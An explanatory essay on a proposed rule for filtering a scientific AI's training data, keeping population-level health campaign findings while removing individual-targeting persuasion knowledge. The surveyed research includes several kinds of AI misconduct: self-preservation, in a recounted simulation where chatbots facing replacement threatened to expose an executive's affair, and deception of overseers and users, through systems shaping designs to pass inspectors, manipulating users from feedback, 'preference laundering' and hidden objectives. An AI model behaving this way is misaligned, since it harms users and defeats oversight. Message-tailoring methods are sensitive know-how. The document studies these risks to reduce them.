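# Population-level health communication findings and individual-targeting knowledge: a rule for filtering AI training data

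## Why keep knowledge of people out of a scientific AI

The population–individual rule is a possible way to filter the training data of a scientific AI system. Biomedical journals publish much research on changing people's behavior, such as persuading smokers to quit or parents to vaccinate their children. Under the rule, developers would keep findings about which campaigns influence whole populations and remove knowledge that helps to understand and influence a particular person. The hope is that the system would stay useful to medicine and become less able to manipulate anyone. The rule grows out of an older idea in AI safety (the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm) that a scientific AI system would be safer if it knew little about human psychology.

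### How training text shapes a model

A language model is a program that produces text. It acquires most of its knowledge during pre-training, when it repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as using billions or trillions of examples and taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model picks up facts about both cells and people from regularities in the text, so a medical paper that discusses patients' fears is a source of knowledge about fear as well as medicine. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using chosen examples and rewards for good answers.

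A training-data filter removes chosen text before training, so that the model never learns from it. Developers already filter their data to drop duplicates, protect privacy and remove dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes the goal as capability shaping, or reducing unwanted abilities without harming the wanted ones. For example, a developer might want a model that helps with biology research but not with synthesising bioweapons or running disinformation campaigns.

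After building a product, developers can add safeguards that detect and block harmful requests or replies, but the model still has the knowledge, and a determined user may find another way to extract it. Effective filtering of the training data keeps that knowledge out of the model, unless the model can reconstruct it from the text that remains.

### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, from early 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, set out the case for keeping knowledge of people out of AI systems. A human model is whatever in an AI system lets it predict how people think, judge or react. Kumar and Garrabrant mainly had in mind models that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences or approval. Their example is a model that accurately predicts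 whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. It captures what people approve of with limited time and information, which may differ from what they would want on reflection.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system has a model of humans. Suppose engineers want a very capable AI system to design the mass transit system for a new city. They first run it in an isolated test environment on data for an imaginary city, then on more outlandish data to see whether it still works. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. If the system has no human model, it had little means of aiming at the engineers' approval, so a design that looks good is probably good. But if it has one, the design may look good partly because of features that please inspectors. The engineers cannot separate those features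 from the ones that serve passengers, because their own judgement is the only measure they have.

As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a system's designs are good and every good design passes inspection. If one bad design in ten also passes, the probability that a passing design is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 percent. If the system can anticipate its inspectors so well that eight bad designs in ten pass, that probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 percent. Passing inspection is therefore much weaker evidence that a design is good when the system knows its inspectors, even though the inspectors do the same work.

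Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence, in which an audit adds less the more information the system's outputs share with the auditors' judgement. They compare it to an exam, where the mark reflects a student's knowledge if the student studied the material. If the student studied past tests instead, the mark reflects skill at passing tests, and a higher mark is weaker evidence of anything else. Leaving out human models does not entirely remove the problem, because engineers who repeatedly reject flawed designs and debug the system may end up with a version whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that searches directly for designs people will approve.

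Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that if a programming error left a system pursuing some objective without limit, an abstract objective, such as solving puzzles, would be better than one close to human preferences, where an error as small as a reversed sign could produce the worst outcomes. They add that a psychological model of people makes it easier for a system to hide its activity or get past security, because the model helps it predict which mistakes people will make. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," meaning that a system built to model people is similar in design to one that manipulates them.

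By February 2021 Garrabrant had described this closeness more exactly. Overseers who look inside a system might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but Garrabrant saw little hope that they could tell whether a system was modeling people for a legitimate purpose or in order to manipulate them. This is a problem for any rule that admits only some knowledge of people, because it gives up the boundary between physics and people, which Garrabrant thought was the easiest to watch.

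Kumar and Garrabrant did not present their case for avoiding human models as decisive. Even the statement of a task such as designing a transit system conveys something about the people who will ride it, and an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. It is also hard to specify a useful task completely without relying on the system to understand what people mean. They concluded that human modelling is worth doing either very well or not at all, and that developers should probably decide which early. They added that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Language models learn from human text, which puts a filter for them at a disadvantage.

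### STEM AI and the question of degree

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a training plan called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that it was not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger argues that an AI without complex models of human behaviour would be far less able to trick its developers.

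Hubinger acknowledges several drawbacks. Confining the system to technical problems could severely limit its usefulness, although protein folding or cures for major illnesses might bring large enough benefits to compensate. The system also could not help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because its safety comes from not modeling people at all. Hubinger considers this a weakness that none of the other ten proposals shares. STEM AI might therefore produce a "vulnerable world", in which new technology makes advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer. The confinement could also fail, because a model that works only on technical problems could still create other models that are not limited to them.

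In a February 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah disputed how sharp the boundary is between systems that model people and systems that don't. He preferred to rate systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model people, and thought a system's rating depends mainly on the task developers set and less on the source of its training feedback. Garrabrant replied that people reveal a good deal about themselves when they give feedback on how a system reasons and not only on its results. Shah agreed in the case of physics, and guessed, with a number he made up on the spot, that such feedback might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten. He guessed that it would add perhaps 1 percent in sales or marketing, because those tasks already require so much knowledge of people.

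Shah partly agreed, and thought it plausible that developers should not build systems for tasks that demand a lot of human modelling, because those tasks are close to manipulation. But Shah doubted that a plan relying on AI without human models would succeed, and feared such a system more than the alternatives once its intelligence far exceeded the human level. If it had goals, it would have a reason to learn about people, and it might do so quickly.

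Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had a similar worry about relying on secrecy. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) considers a system that learns to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly, as its trainers want. Hiding facts about people might make that prediction harder. But some information would still leak, because anything humans have made reveals something about how they think. Christiano was also uneasy about a method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner.

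The disagreement over degree affects the case for a partial filter. If human modelling is worth doing very well or not at all, there is little reason to remove only some knowledge of people. If modelling comes in degrees, a partial filter could help, though by Shah's reasoning it might not reduce modelling much if the system's task stayed the same.

### Persuasion and manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Within this, they distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity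 to reason by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. The study treats coercion (restricting a person's options by force) and nudging (rearranging the setting in which a person chooses) separately.

A leaflet that gives a smoker accurate figures on lung disease is rational persuasion. A chatbot that notices the smoker's guilt about a child and invents a frightening story about children of smokers is manipulative, even if the smoker quits and lives longer. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm in such cases. Manipulation always involves process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change goes against the person's interests.

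Other researchers put more weight on concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. The definitions overlap a good deal, but they can differ when a system announces its goal and then exploits a bias to reach it. Damage to reasoning is the more useful test for a training-data filter, because research papers describe biases and how to exploit them, while a hidden objective comes from whoever builds or instructs the system.

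### The rule for a biomedical system

A developer could leave psychology out of a mathematics system and lose little, but it is harder to separate from biomedicine. On Shah's scale, protein chemistry is close to physics, while some of public health is close to marketing. A vaccine does little good if few people agree to take it, and a pill for high blood pressure fails if patients stop taking it, so medical researchers run trials of reminder letters, warning labels and counselling as well as drugs. A system trained on none of this research could predict how well a vaccine works in the body but would be of little use to a health department trying to raise uptake.

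The law professor Martin Skladany, in *Here’s How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, would ban behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data while leaving room for exceptions in medical and public health research. A biomedical system falls within the exception, so its developers would still have to decide which behavioural research to let in. The population–individual rule is one way to decide:

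Before training a scientific AI system, developers following this rule keep text that reports how much a message or campaign shifts a group on average, and remove text that helps a reader assess a particular person and choose what will influence that person.

The rule keeps population-level findings and removes individual-targeting knowledge. A trial that compares vaccination rates between towns sent one letter and towns sent another yields a population-level finding. A manual for working out from someone's messages which fears to exploit is individual-targeting knowledge.

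The best short reason for the rule is that a health department needs to know what works across a population, while someone who wants to manipulate a particular person needs to know about that person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours teaching models about individuals, acknowledges that a model that knows a user's values and emotional vulnerabilities can pick the argument or framing most likely to overcome that user's resistance, whereas advertising and propaganda have had to appeal broadly. If so, removing individual-targeting knowledge would greatly hinder the manipulator with little effect on the health department.

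That reasoning assumes that population-level findings are of little help in influencing one person, and that knowledge of the person adds much to a system's influence. The rule also does not separate persuasion from manipulation. A national campaign can mislead millions of people with a single false poster, and a doctor who chooses an honest explanation to suit a patient's worries is using individual-targeting knowledge well. At most, the rule can remove a means of manipulation, and doing so also prevents some good uses of the same knowledge.

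*Behaviorist genie*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the nearest precedent, an AI that may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. According to the page, this design would need, among other things, a class of human models known to be safe and a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human. The population–individual rule is less demanding because it restricts what a system reads but not what it works out later. It also sacrifices much less usefulness. One commenter on the Arbital page thought it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, but that objection applies less to a rule that lets a medical system keep its public health literature.

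### Three threats

The rule's value depends on who is manipulating whom. In the transit example, a system influences its own overseers, the people who test it, approve its work and can shut it down. There are few of them, and the system may deal with each one for a long time, so knowledge of particular people would be especially useful to it. Skladany recounts a simulation run by Anthropic, an AI developer, in which chatbots with access to an executive's emails learned that the executive was about to replace them. The emails also hinted at an extramarital affair, and the chatbots often threatened to expose it. A training-data filter could not have removed these facts, because the chatbots got them from the emails.

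An operator may also use a system to influence the public, for money or for political ends, and in this case the system does what its operator asks. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* summarises work by Sabour and colleagues, who gave conversational agents hidden objectives and found that the agents could steer users toward harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions on which tactics to use. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the Report found measurable changes in people's beliefs in experiments but little evidence so far of AI-generated content manipulating people at scale, and noted that such content is hard to detect. An operator who wants to sway an electorate may not need to know about any one voter, and could find the population-level findings that the rule keeps useful on their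 own.

Finally, a system may come to manipulate its users without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train models on human approval, and a model can earn approval by misleading the person who gives it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues as evidence that optimising for human feedback teaches language models to do this. Over time, the manipulation could change users' wishes as well as their beliefs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what its users want toward its own objectives while appearing to serve them. Such a model learns to manipulate from its users' reactions, and it could do so even if its training data included no papers on persuasion.

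## What population-level findings say and do not say

A population-level finding is usually an average effect, the mean difference an intervention makes across everyone studied. If a campaign raises vaccination in a city from 40 to 43 percent, its average effect is 3 percentage points. The population–individual rule would leave such results in a system's training data, so the rule's value depends partly on how much influence someone gains by knowing them.

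### How researchers measure an average effect

Each person has two possible outcomes, one with the campaign and one without it. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome after seeing the campaign and Y(0) the same person's outcome without it, where 1 means vaccinated and 0 means unvaccinated. The campaign's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of these differences over all N people:

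average effect = (1/N) × Σ [Y(1) − Y(0)]

No one can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the campaign. Comparing people who happened to see it with people who didn't could mislead, because those who saw it may already have been more interested in their health. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to see the campaign or not. If the groups are large, they will be similar in age, income, temperament and all other traits, including those nobody measured. The difference between the groups' mean outcomes is then a good estimate of the campaign's average effect, and the researchers need no psychological knowledge of anyone in either group.

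A trial can randomly assign individual people. In *Randomised experimental evaluation of a social media campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccination*, Evans, Bingenheimer and colleagues (2024) recruited unvaccinated Nigerian adults through Facebook. In the first of two experiments, they randomly assigned each person to see zero, about 8 or about 16 campaign posts, and asked a month later whether the person had received a vaccine. They found that vaccination increased among people who received the posts.

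Researchers often can't control what each person sees, or have outcome data only for whole areas. In those cases they can randomise places, such as towns, counties or television markets. This gives them fewer units to compare, so chance differences matter more. Effects can also spill over boundaries. If a campaign reduces infections in one district, the district next door may have fewer infections too, which makes the campaign look less effective than it was.

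### The doctors' and nurses' trial

In late 2020, as COVID-19 cases rose across the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised people to stay home for the holidays. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Facebook ads featuring doctors and nurses could persuade people to follow that advice. The trial randomised places on a very large scale. The clinicians recorded 20-second videos on their phones. In the Thanksgiving script, they gave their name and institution and told viewers that "the best way to show your love is to stay home."

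The trial covered 820 counties in 13 states. Breza and colleagues had public data on movement by county and on infections by zip code (a postal area smaller than a county), so they randomised in two stages. They first assigned half of the counties to high intensity and half to low intensity. Each zip code then had a three-in-four chance of receiving the ads in a high-intensity county and a one-in-four chance in a low-intensity county. This let them compare travel between the two groups of counties, and infections between zip codes that did and didn't receive the ads. The ads reached about 12 million people before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas. The researchers left some rural, heavily Republican counties out of the Christmas campaign because they feared a backlash.

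The movement data came from Facebook users who had agreed to share their location. Facebook divides the map into squares about 600 metres wide and counts how many squares each user passes through in a day. It totals the counts for each county, adds random noise to make individuals hard to identify, and publishes the county's average relative to February 2020. It leaves out counties with fewer than 300 users.

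In the three days before each holiday, people in high-intensity counties travelled 4.4 percent less than in February 2020, and people in low-intensity counties 3.6 percent less. After adjusting for earlier differences in travel, Breza and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.99 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) from 0.37 to 1.62. This probably understates the ads' potential effect, because many zip codes in the low-intensity counties also received them. If the effect grows in proportion to coverage, advertising in every zip code would reduce travel by about 2 percentage points compared with advertising in none.

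The ads did not detectably change the share of people who left home on the holiday itself, about 72 percent in both groups. But in the two weeks that began five days after each holiday, infections were 3.5 percent lower in zip codes that received the ads. This result is less certain than the travel result because its confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 6.2 percent, and the Thanksgiving campaign alone had no statistically significant effect on infections.

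Breza and colleagues recruited no individuals and used no individual-level data. They published the scripts, the advertising settings and the averages, which show what the campaign achieved but not whether any particular Minnesota resident cancelled a trip, or why. Facebook did use knowledge of individuals to deliver the ads. It auctions each chance to show an ad, and the winner depends partly on an estimate of whether that user will engage with it. Breza and colleagues mention these estimates but don't explain how Facebook makes them. Someone repeating the campaign wouldn't need to know, because Facebook applies the estimates itself when it delivers the ads.

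### Campaigns that ran for months or years

The holiday ads ran for about two weeks at a time, and their effect on infections seems to have faded soon afterwards. A much longer campaign, the CDC's "Tips From Former Smokers", began in 2012 and showed what smoking had done to real people. One ad featured a man with a hole in his throat where his larynx had been.

Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, used a national survey of 9,653 smokers to estimate the effect of the Tips campaign up to 2018. They compared quit attempts across television markets and periods with different amounts of advertising. They measured advertising in gross rating points, which are the percentage of an audience that an ad reaches multiplied by the number of times those people see it. The campaign averaged 1,200 points a quarter,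 as if 80 percent of smokers had each seen an ad 15 times. At that level, the share of smokers who tried to quit in a quarter was 3.9 percentage points higher than without the campaign.

Over seven years this came to about 16.4 million quit attempts. About 7.2 percent of the people who tried to quit were still not smoking six months later, and the researchers assumed from earlier studies that 15.3 percent of that group would relapse over the following year. That leaves 16.4 million × 0.072 × 0.847, or about 1 million lasting quits, roughly one for every 16 attempts.

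This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Markets with more advertising may have differed in other ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for, and the CDC was evaluating its own campaign. *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign* (Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar association in a second national survey, so the first result is less likely to be a quirk of that survey. *Does Digital Video Advertising Increase Population-Level Reach of Multimedia Campaigns?* reports that researchers also randomly chose 67 television markets to receive extra advertising in 2013, which is a sounder basis for measuring the effect of the amount of advertising.

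The national ads stopped around September 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump* (2026) reports that an organisation that runs telephone quit lines in 19 states received 25 percent fewer calls in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. This is consistent with the ads having had an effect, but the CDC had also closed its smoking office, and many states had cut tobacco control staff. Smoking continued to decline, from 42 percent of US adults in the mid-1960s to 9 percent in 2025, according to ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026). Advertising, taxes, price rises and smoking bans all contributed to that fall.

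### The usual size and cost of an effect

Long, Bingenheimer and colleagues (2026), in *A Social Media Campaign to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination*, calculated the cost of persuading people through a ten-month campaign in Nigeria. Local celebrities, health workers and religious and business leaders promoted vaccination on Facebook and Instagram in six states. Among the "persuadable middle", unvaccinated people who had not firmly decided either way, vaccination rose by 7.8 percentage points more in those states than in the rest of the country. This group made up about 20 percent of the sample, so the effect across everyone reached was about 0.20 × 7.8, or 1.57 points.

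The researchers estimated the cost at $54.70 per additional person vaccinated, with a plausible range from $20.90 to $163. Dividing the total cost of $1.15 million by the additional vaccinations (1.57 percent of 1.87 million people) gives only about $39. The published figure is probably higher because it averages many simulated results, including some in which the campaign barely worked and each additional vaccination was very expensive. The study is also limited because the states were not randomised and 64.5 percent of the Facebook users screened were already vaccinated, at a time when the national rate was far lower.

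*Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) pooled 819 randomised experiments on COVID-19 vaccine advertising to estimate the usual size of an effect. It included nearly every relevant experiment run on Facebook and Instagram between December 2020 and November 2021, whether or not it had succeeded, so the tendency to publish only successes did not distort the result. The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. On average, they raised the share of favourable survey answers, such as agreeing that vaccines are safe, by 0.55 percentage points from a baseline of 55.7 percent.

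Multiplying 2.1 billion people by 0.55 percent gives about 11.6 million people influenced, at $3.41 each. The ads had a larger effect, 1.23 points, on knowing how to get a vaccine, but Athey and colleagues detected no average effect on willingness to take one. Their estimate of $5.68 per additional vaccination is therefore less certain than the survey result. They calculated it by dividing $3.41 by 0.6, the correlation between survey answers and vaccination rates across US counties, but an ad that changes someone's answer may not change what that person does.

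The Nigerian campaign looks about ten times as expensive mostly because the researchers counted different costs. Athey and colleagues counted only spending on advertising, while Long and colleagues included design, staff, evaluation and the time people spent looking at the posts. Advertising in Nigeria cost about $102,000, or roughly $3.50 per additional vaccination. Someone who already had a message could therefore influence people for far less than the full cost.

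### Rose's argument for small shifts

Even an effect of half a percentage point can matter when it applies to a whole population. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) explained why small changes across a population can matter more than large changes in a few people. He distinguished two questions: why one person falls ill, and why one population has more illness than another. The first leads to a high-risk strategy, in which doctors find and treat the most vulnerable people. The second leads to a population strategy, which tries to lower everyone's risk.

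In a hypothetical city of one million people, 50,000 each have a 10 percent chance of a heart attack over the next decade, and the other 950,000 each have a 2 percent chance. The high-risk group will have about 5,000 heart attacks, and the larger group will have about 19,000 because it has so many more people. A drug that halves the risk of every high-risk person would prevent about 2,500 heart attacks. Reducing salt in processed food enough to lower everyone's risk by 15 percent would prevent about 3,600.

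The salt reduction does very little for any one person. A low-risk person's chance of a heart attack falls from 2 percent to 1.7 percent, and they will probably never notice a benefit. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* calls this Rose's "prevention paradox", in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part.

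*Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that treating the high-risk group can be more efficient than the population strategy when most cases arise in that group. If the 950,000 people in the example had only a 0.2 percent chance of a heart attack, the city would have 6,900 heart attacks in all. Lowering everyone's risk by 15 percent would then prevent about 1,000 of them, while the drug would prevent 2,500.

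Rose was writing about disease, and he favoured measures such as regulation over changing people's habits one by one. But the same arithmetic applies to persuasion. At the average effect Athey and colleagues found, an ad shown to 10 million people changes about 55,000 survey answers. Someone who won over half the people they talked to would need 110,000 conversations to match the ad.

### What someone could do with an average effect

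A population-level finding can still confer great influence. In October 2021, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues paid YouTube to show a 27-second video of Donald Trump recommending COVID-19 vaccines in interviews on Fox News (*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, 2023). They advertised in 1,014 counties chosen at random from a pool where vaccination lagged, and spent a little under $100,000. They estimated that the video led to about 104,000 additional vaccinations, or roughly one per dollar spent and one for every 116 times the ad appeared.

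The average county gained an estimated 103 vaccinations, but the standard error was 79, so the true effect could be close to zero. At the lower end of the 90 percent confidence interval, each vaccination cost about $59. If the central estimate is right, a small research team changed the behaviour of as many people as live in a small city, using one video and no knowledge of any particular viewer.

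Someone who read these studies could choose a messenger and a script, decide where and how often to show the ad, and estimate the cost of persuading a given number of people. *Impact of behavioral insights-informed social media campaigns on HPV vaccination in Bangladesh* (Agha, 2026) evaluated ads for a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The same posts were associated with a rise in vaccination of 5.3 percentage points when they ran across whole regions and 11.8 points when they ran within a kilometre of selected schools. The two approaches ran in different parts of the country, so local conditions may explain some of the gap. Advertisers could choose the locations for either approach from a map.

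These uses matter most to an operator who wants to sway the public, since a shift of half a percentage point could decide a close election. But some of the campaign literature would be less useful to the operator than it looks. Of the 819 experiments that Athey and colleagues pooled, only 99 had a statistically significant result at the 10 percent level, and about 82 would be expected to by chance even if no campaign had worked. An operator who copied a single successful campaign could easily be copying one that only appeared to work by chance. Breza and colleagues also warn that a different message, messenger or length of campaign might have given different results.

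A small average effect can matter in a campaign that reaches millions of people, but it is far less useful for persuading one person. Suppose an AI system were trying to get a particular safety inspector to approve its work, and had a message with an average effect as large as that of the vaccine ads. If the inspector were typical of the people studied, the message would raise the chance of a favourable answer from 55.7 to about 56.3 percent.

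The average also doesn't show how individuals differ. A gain of 3 percentage points could mean that a message persuaded 3 people in every 100 and left the rest unmoved, or that it persuaded 8 and put off 5 who would otherwise have agreed. A simple randomised comparison gives the same result in both cases, because researchers never see the same person both with and without the message. Someone who used the message on one person would not know whether it was likely to persuade that person or backfire. Conditional effects, or averages among people who share stated characteristics, narrow the possibilities, but people within each group still vary.

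Even a very strong cause can explain little about why one person's outcome differs from another's. *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, gives an example from a long-running study of British civil servants. Smokers accounted for 95 percent of the lung cancer deaths. Yet age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7 percent of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers did not die of the disease.

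## What it takes to tailor a message to one person

Knowing a message's average effect helps little in persuading a particular person. Since the 1980s, health researchers have tried to improve on a single message for everyone by tailoring messages to each recipient. Their papers contain much of the biomedical literature's knowledge about targeting individuals, so how much tailoring improves on a single message is a good guide to how much influence the population–individual rule would remove.

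### Segmentation, targeting and tailoring

Most health campaigns begin with audience segmentation, which *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment* defines as dividing an audience into smaller groups that differ in some meaningful way. Segments can be demographic, grouping people by age, sex, income or place of residence, or psychographic, grouping them by personality traits, values or attitudes, such as distrust of doctors. Targeting means writing one message for everyone in a segment, whether or not it suits each person.

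*A Systematic Review of Randomized Controlled Trials* adopts the health communication researcher Matthew Kreuter's definition of tailoring as an attempt to reach one specific person using characteristics that are unique to that person, bear on the outcome and come from an individual assessment. A letter that merely opens with a smoker's first name is not tailored under this definition, because the name has no bearing on quitting. Nor is a letter that mentions the smoker's neighbourhood based on a postcode, because nobody assessed the smoker. *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation* uses the term more loosely, counting the insertion of a name as a simple form of tailoring, and *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* notes that the literature uses "targeted" and "tailored" inconsistently.

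Suppose a health department wants smokers to call a free telephone quit line. It could write the message in four ways:

- A generic message for all smokers: "Smoking causes cancer and heart disease. Call the quit line for free help."
- A message for a demographic segment, smokers with young children: "Children who live with a smoker get more chest infections. Call the quit line for free help."
- A message for a psychographic segment, smokers who prize their independence: "You don't take orders from anyone, so why take them from a cigarette? Call the quit line when you're ready."
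- A tailored message for Ruth, a bus driver who has filled in a questionnaire: "You want to quit before your grandson is born next month. Last time you managed three weeks, then started again after a bad shift. Call the quit line and ask for help with planning for the next one."

The department could write the generic message using a trial that compared several slogans. For the message to parents, it would also need to know roughly what matters to parents and have a way to reach them, perhaps through schools. The psychographic message requires a survey of smokers' values and a magazine or website that independent-minded smokers use. Only the last message requires information from Ruth herself. Psychographics refers to the kind of characteristic a message is based on, regardless of how many people receive it, so a programme could also tailor a message to Ruth's own score on a personality test.

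*Using Risk Group Profiles as a Lightweight Qualitative Approach for Intervention Development* calls tailoring the extreme form of targeting and says it is not always the better choice. The decision depends on the budget, how much people's reasons for a behaviour vary, and whether the sender can assess individuals. If nearly all the smokers in a town relapse for the same reason, one message about that reason will work almost as well as a separate message for each smoker.

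### How a computer-tailored programme works

A counsellor tailors advice by listening to a client and drawing on experience. A computer-tailored programme uses written rules instead, so it can serve many people cheaply. Ruth's message could come from a simplified programme that works as follows.

Ruth begins by filling in the programme's questionnaire about when she means to quit, why she wants to, and what usually makes her smoke. She also rates how sure she is of resisting a cigarette in each of four situations, such as the hour after an argument, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

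The programme then scores her answers by reducing them to a few categories. Many programmes use the stages of change, which sort people by their readiness to act. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* (Latimer, Brawley and Bassett, 2010) describes five stages for exercise. People in precontemplation do not intend to become active in the next six months. People in contemplation are considering it within six months, and people in preparation within 30 days. Those in the action stage have started, and those in maintenance have kept going for at least six months. Ruth hopes to quit within the month, so a version of the scheme for smoking would place her in preparation. Her four confidence ratings (2, 1, 3 and 2) average 2, and the programme treats any average below 3 as low.

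Decision rules connect each category to a piece of text. One rule might give everyone in the preparation stage help choosing a quit date. Another might give everyone with low confidence a story about a similar person who succeeded.

The text comes from a message library that the designers wrote in advance. Suppose the library holds one paragraph for each of 5 stages, 3 reasons for quitting, 2 levels of confidence and 4 triggers for smoking. The designers write only 14 paragraphs, but the programme can assemble them into 5 × 3 × 2 × 4, or 120, different letters. *The eHealth Behavior Management Model* describes a variant without a library, in which software assesses a person's readiness to change and then directs them to existing websites the designers selected beforehand.

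Finally, Ruth receives her letter. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* distinguishes three mechanisms that such a letter can combine. Personalisation adds familiar details, such as her name. Feedback tells her something about herself, for instance that her confidence is lowest under stress. Adaptation selects the content that suits her. People tend to find tailored material more relevant than ordinary leaflets, read it more thoroughly and discuss it more often.

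Some programmes assess people once and base all later messages on those answers. Others repeat the questionnaire, so a letter sent after a relapse would differ from the first. *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010) pooled the results of 88 programmes on smoking, exercise, diet and breast cancer screening. The effects shrank after the programmes ended, but programmes that reassessed people did better over time than those that assessed them only once.

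Real programmes follow much the same steps. *The Kanker Nazorg Wijzer (Cancer Aftercare Guide) protocol* describes a Dutch website for cancer survivors that uses a screening questionnaire to tell each user which of seven problem areas deserve attention. The user picks one, then receives further tailored information about it and a personal action plan. *Impact of Educational Level on Study Attrition* describes three quit-smoking programmes from Maastricht University based on a different model of change, with phases of awareness, motivation and action. In newer systems, a language model may write the message instead of selecting it, and some phone programmes adapt from moment to moment.

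### Reading methods, matching knowledge and personal data

Ruth's letter has three ingredients, and someone who lacked any one of them would have trouble writing it.

The programme needs a way to assess a person. For Ruth, it uses the questionnaire and the scoring that turns four ratings into "low confidence". Stage-of-change questions, personality tests and any published finding that lets someone infer a trait from behaviour are also ways to do this.

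Tailoring also needs matching knowledge, or knowing which message suits which type of person. Researchers acquire it by testing different messages on different types of people. In *Tailoring health messages to drinking motives*, for example, drinkers saw messages about either the gains from drinking less or the losses from failing to. The messages about losses had the larger effect on people's intentions to cut down, while the messages about gains also raised their confidence that they could. Neither kind changed how strongly alcohol caught people's attention overall, but among people who drank to cope with their feelings, the messages about losses slowed reactions to alcohol-related material. Someone writing a message for a person who drinks to cope could use this conditional effect directly.

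Researchers can also derive the types from people's responses. In *Exploring Response Patterns to Motivational Messages Supporting Physical Activity*, each participant rated 83 messages about exercise, most of which the researchers had adapted from a Canadian diabetes prevention programme. The researchers then looked for groups of participants with similar rating patterns.

Tailoring a message also requires data about the person receiving it, which for Ruth means her answers. Research papers contain almost no such data. The survey company that collected ratings of the exercise messages removed anything that could identify the participants before the researchers received the ratings. Even with identities attached, the data would cover only a few of the millions of people a system might deal with. A system has to get personal data elsewhere, from answers to its questions, from conversations,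 or from records such as the executive's emails in the simulation that Skladany recounts.

A training-data filter can therefore remove reading methods and matching knowledge, which together make up individual-targeting knowledge, but not the data that a system receives after training. Each of these three is of little use without the others. Suppose smokers come in two equally common types, with a message suited to each, and each message persuades 12 percent of the type it suits and 8 percent of the other. Sending either message to everyone persuades 10 percent, and so does guessing each smoker's type. A programme that identifies every smoker's type correctly persuades 12 percent. If it misidentifies a quarter of them, it persuades 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8, or 11 percent, and loses half the benefit of tailoring.

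### Tailored messages compared with generic ones

The reported effect of a tailored programme depends heavily on what the comparison group received. If that group received nothing, the effect includes whatever an ordinary leaflet would have achieved. A comparison with a generic message comes closer to measuring what tailoring added. That comparison is the relevant one for the population–individual rule, because a system that keeps population-level findings can still write a good generic message.

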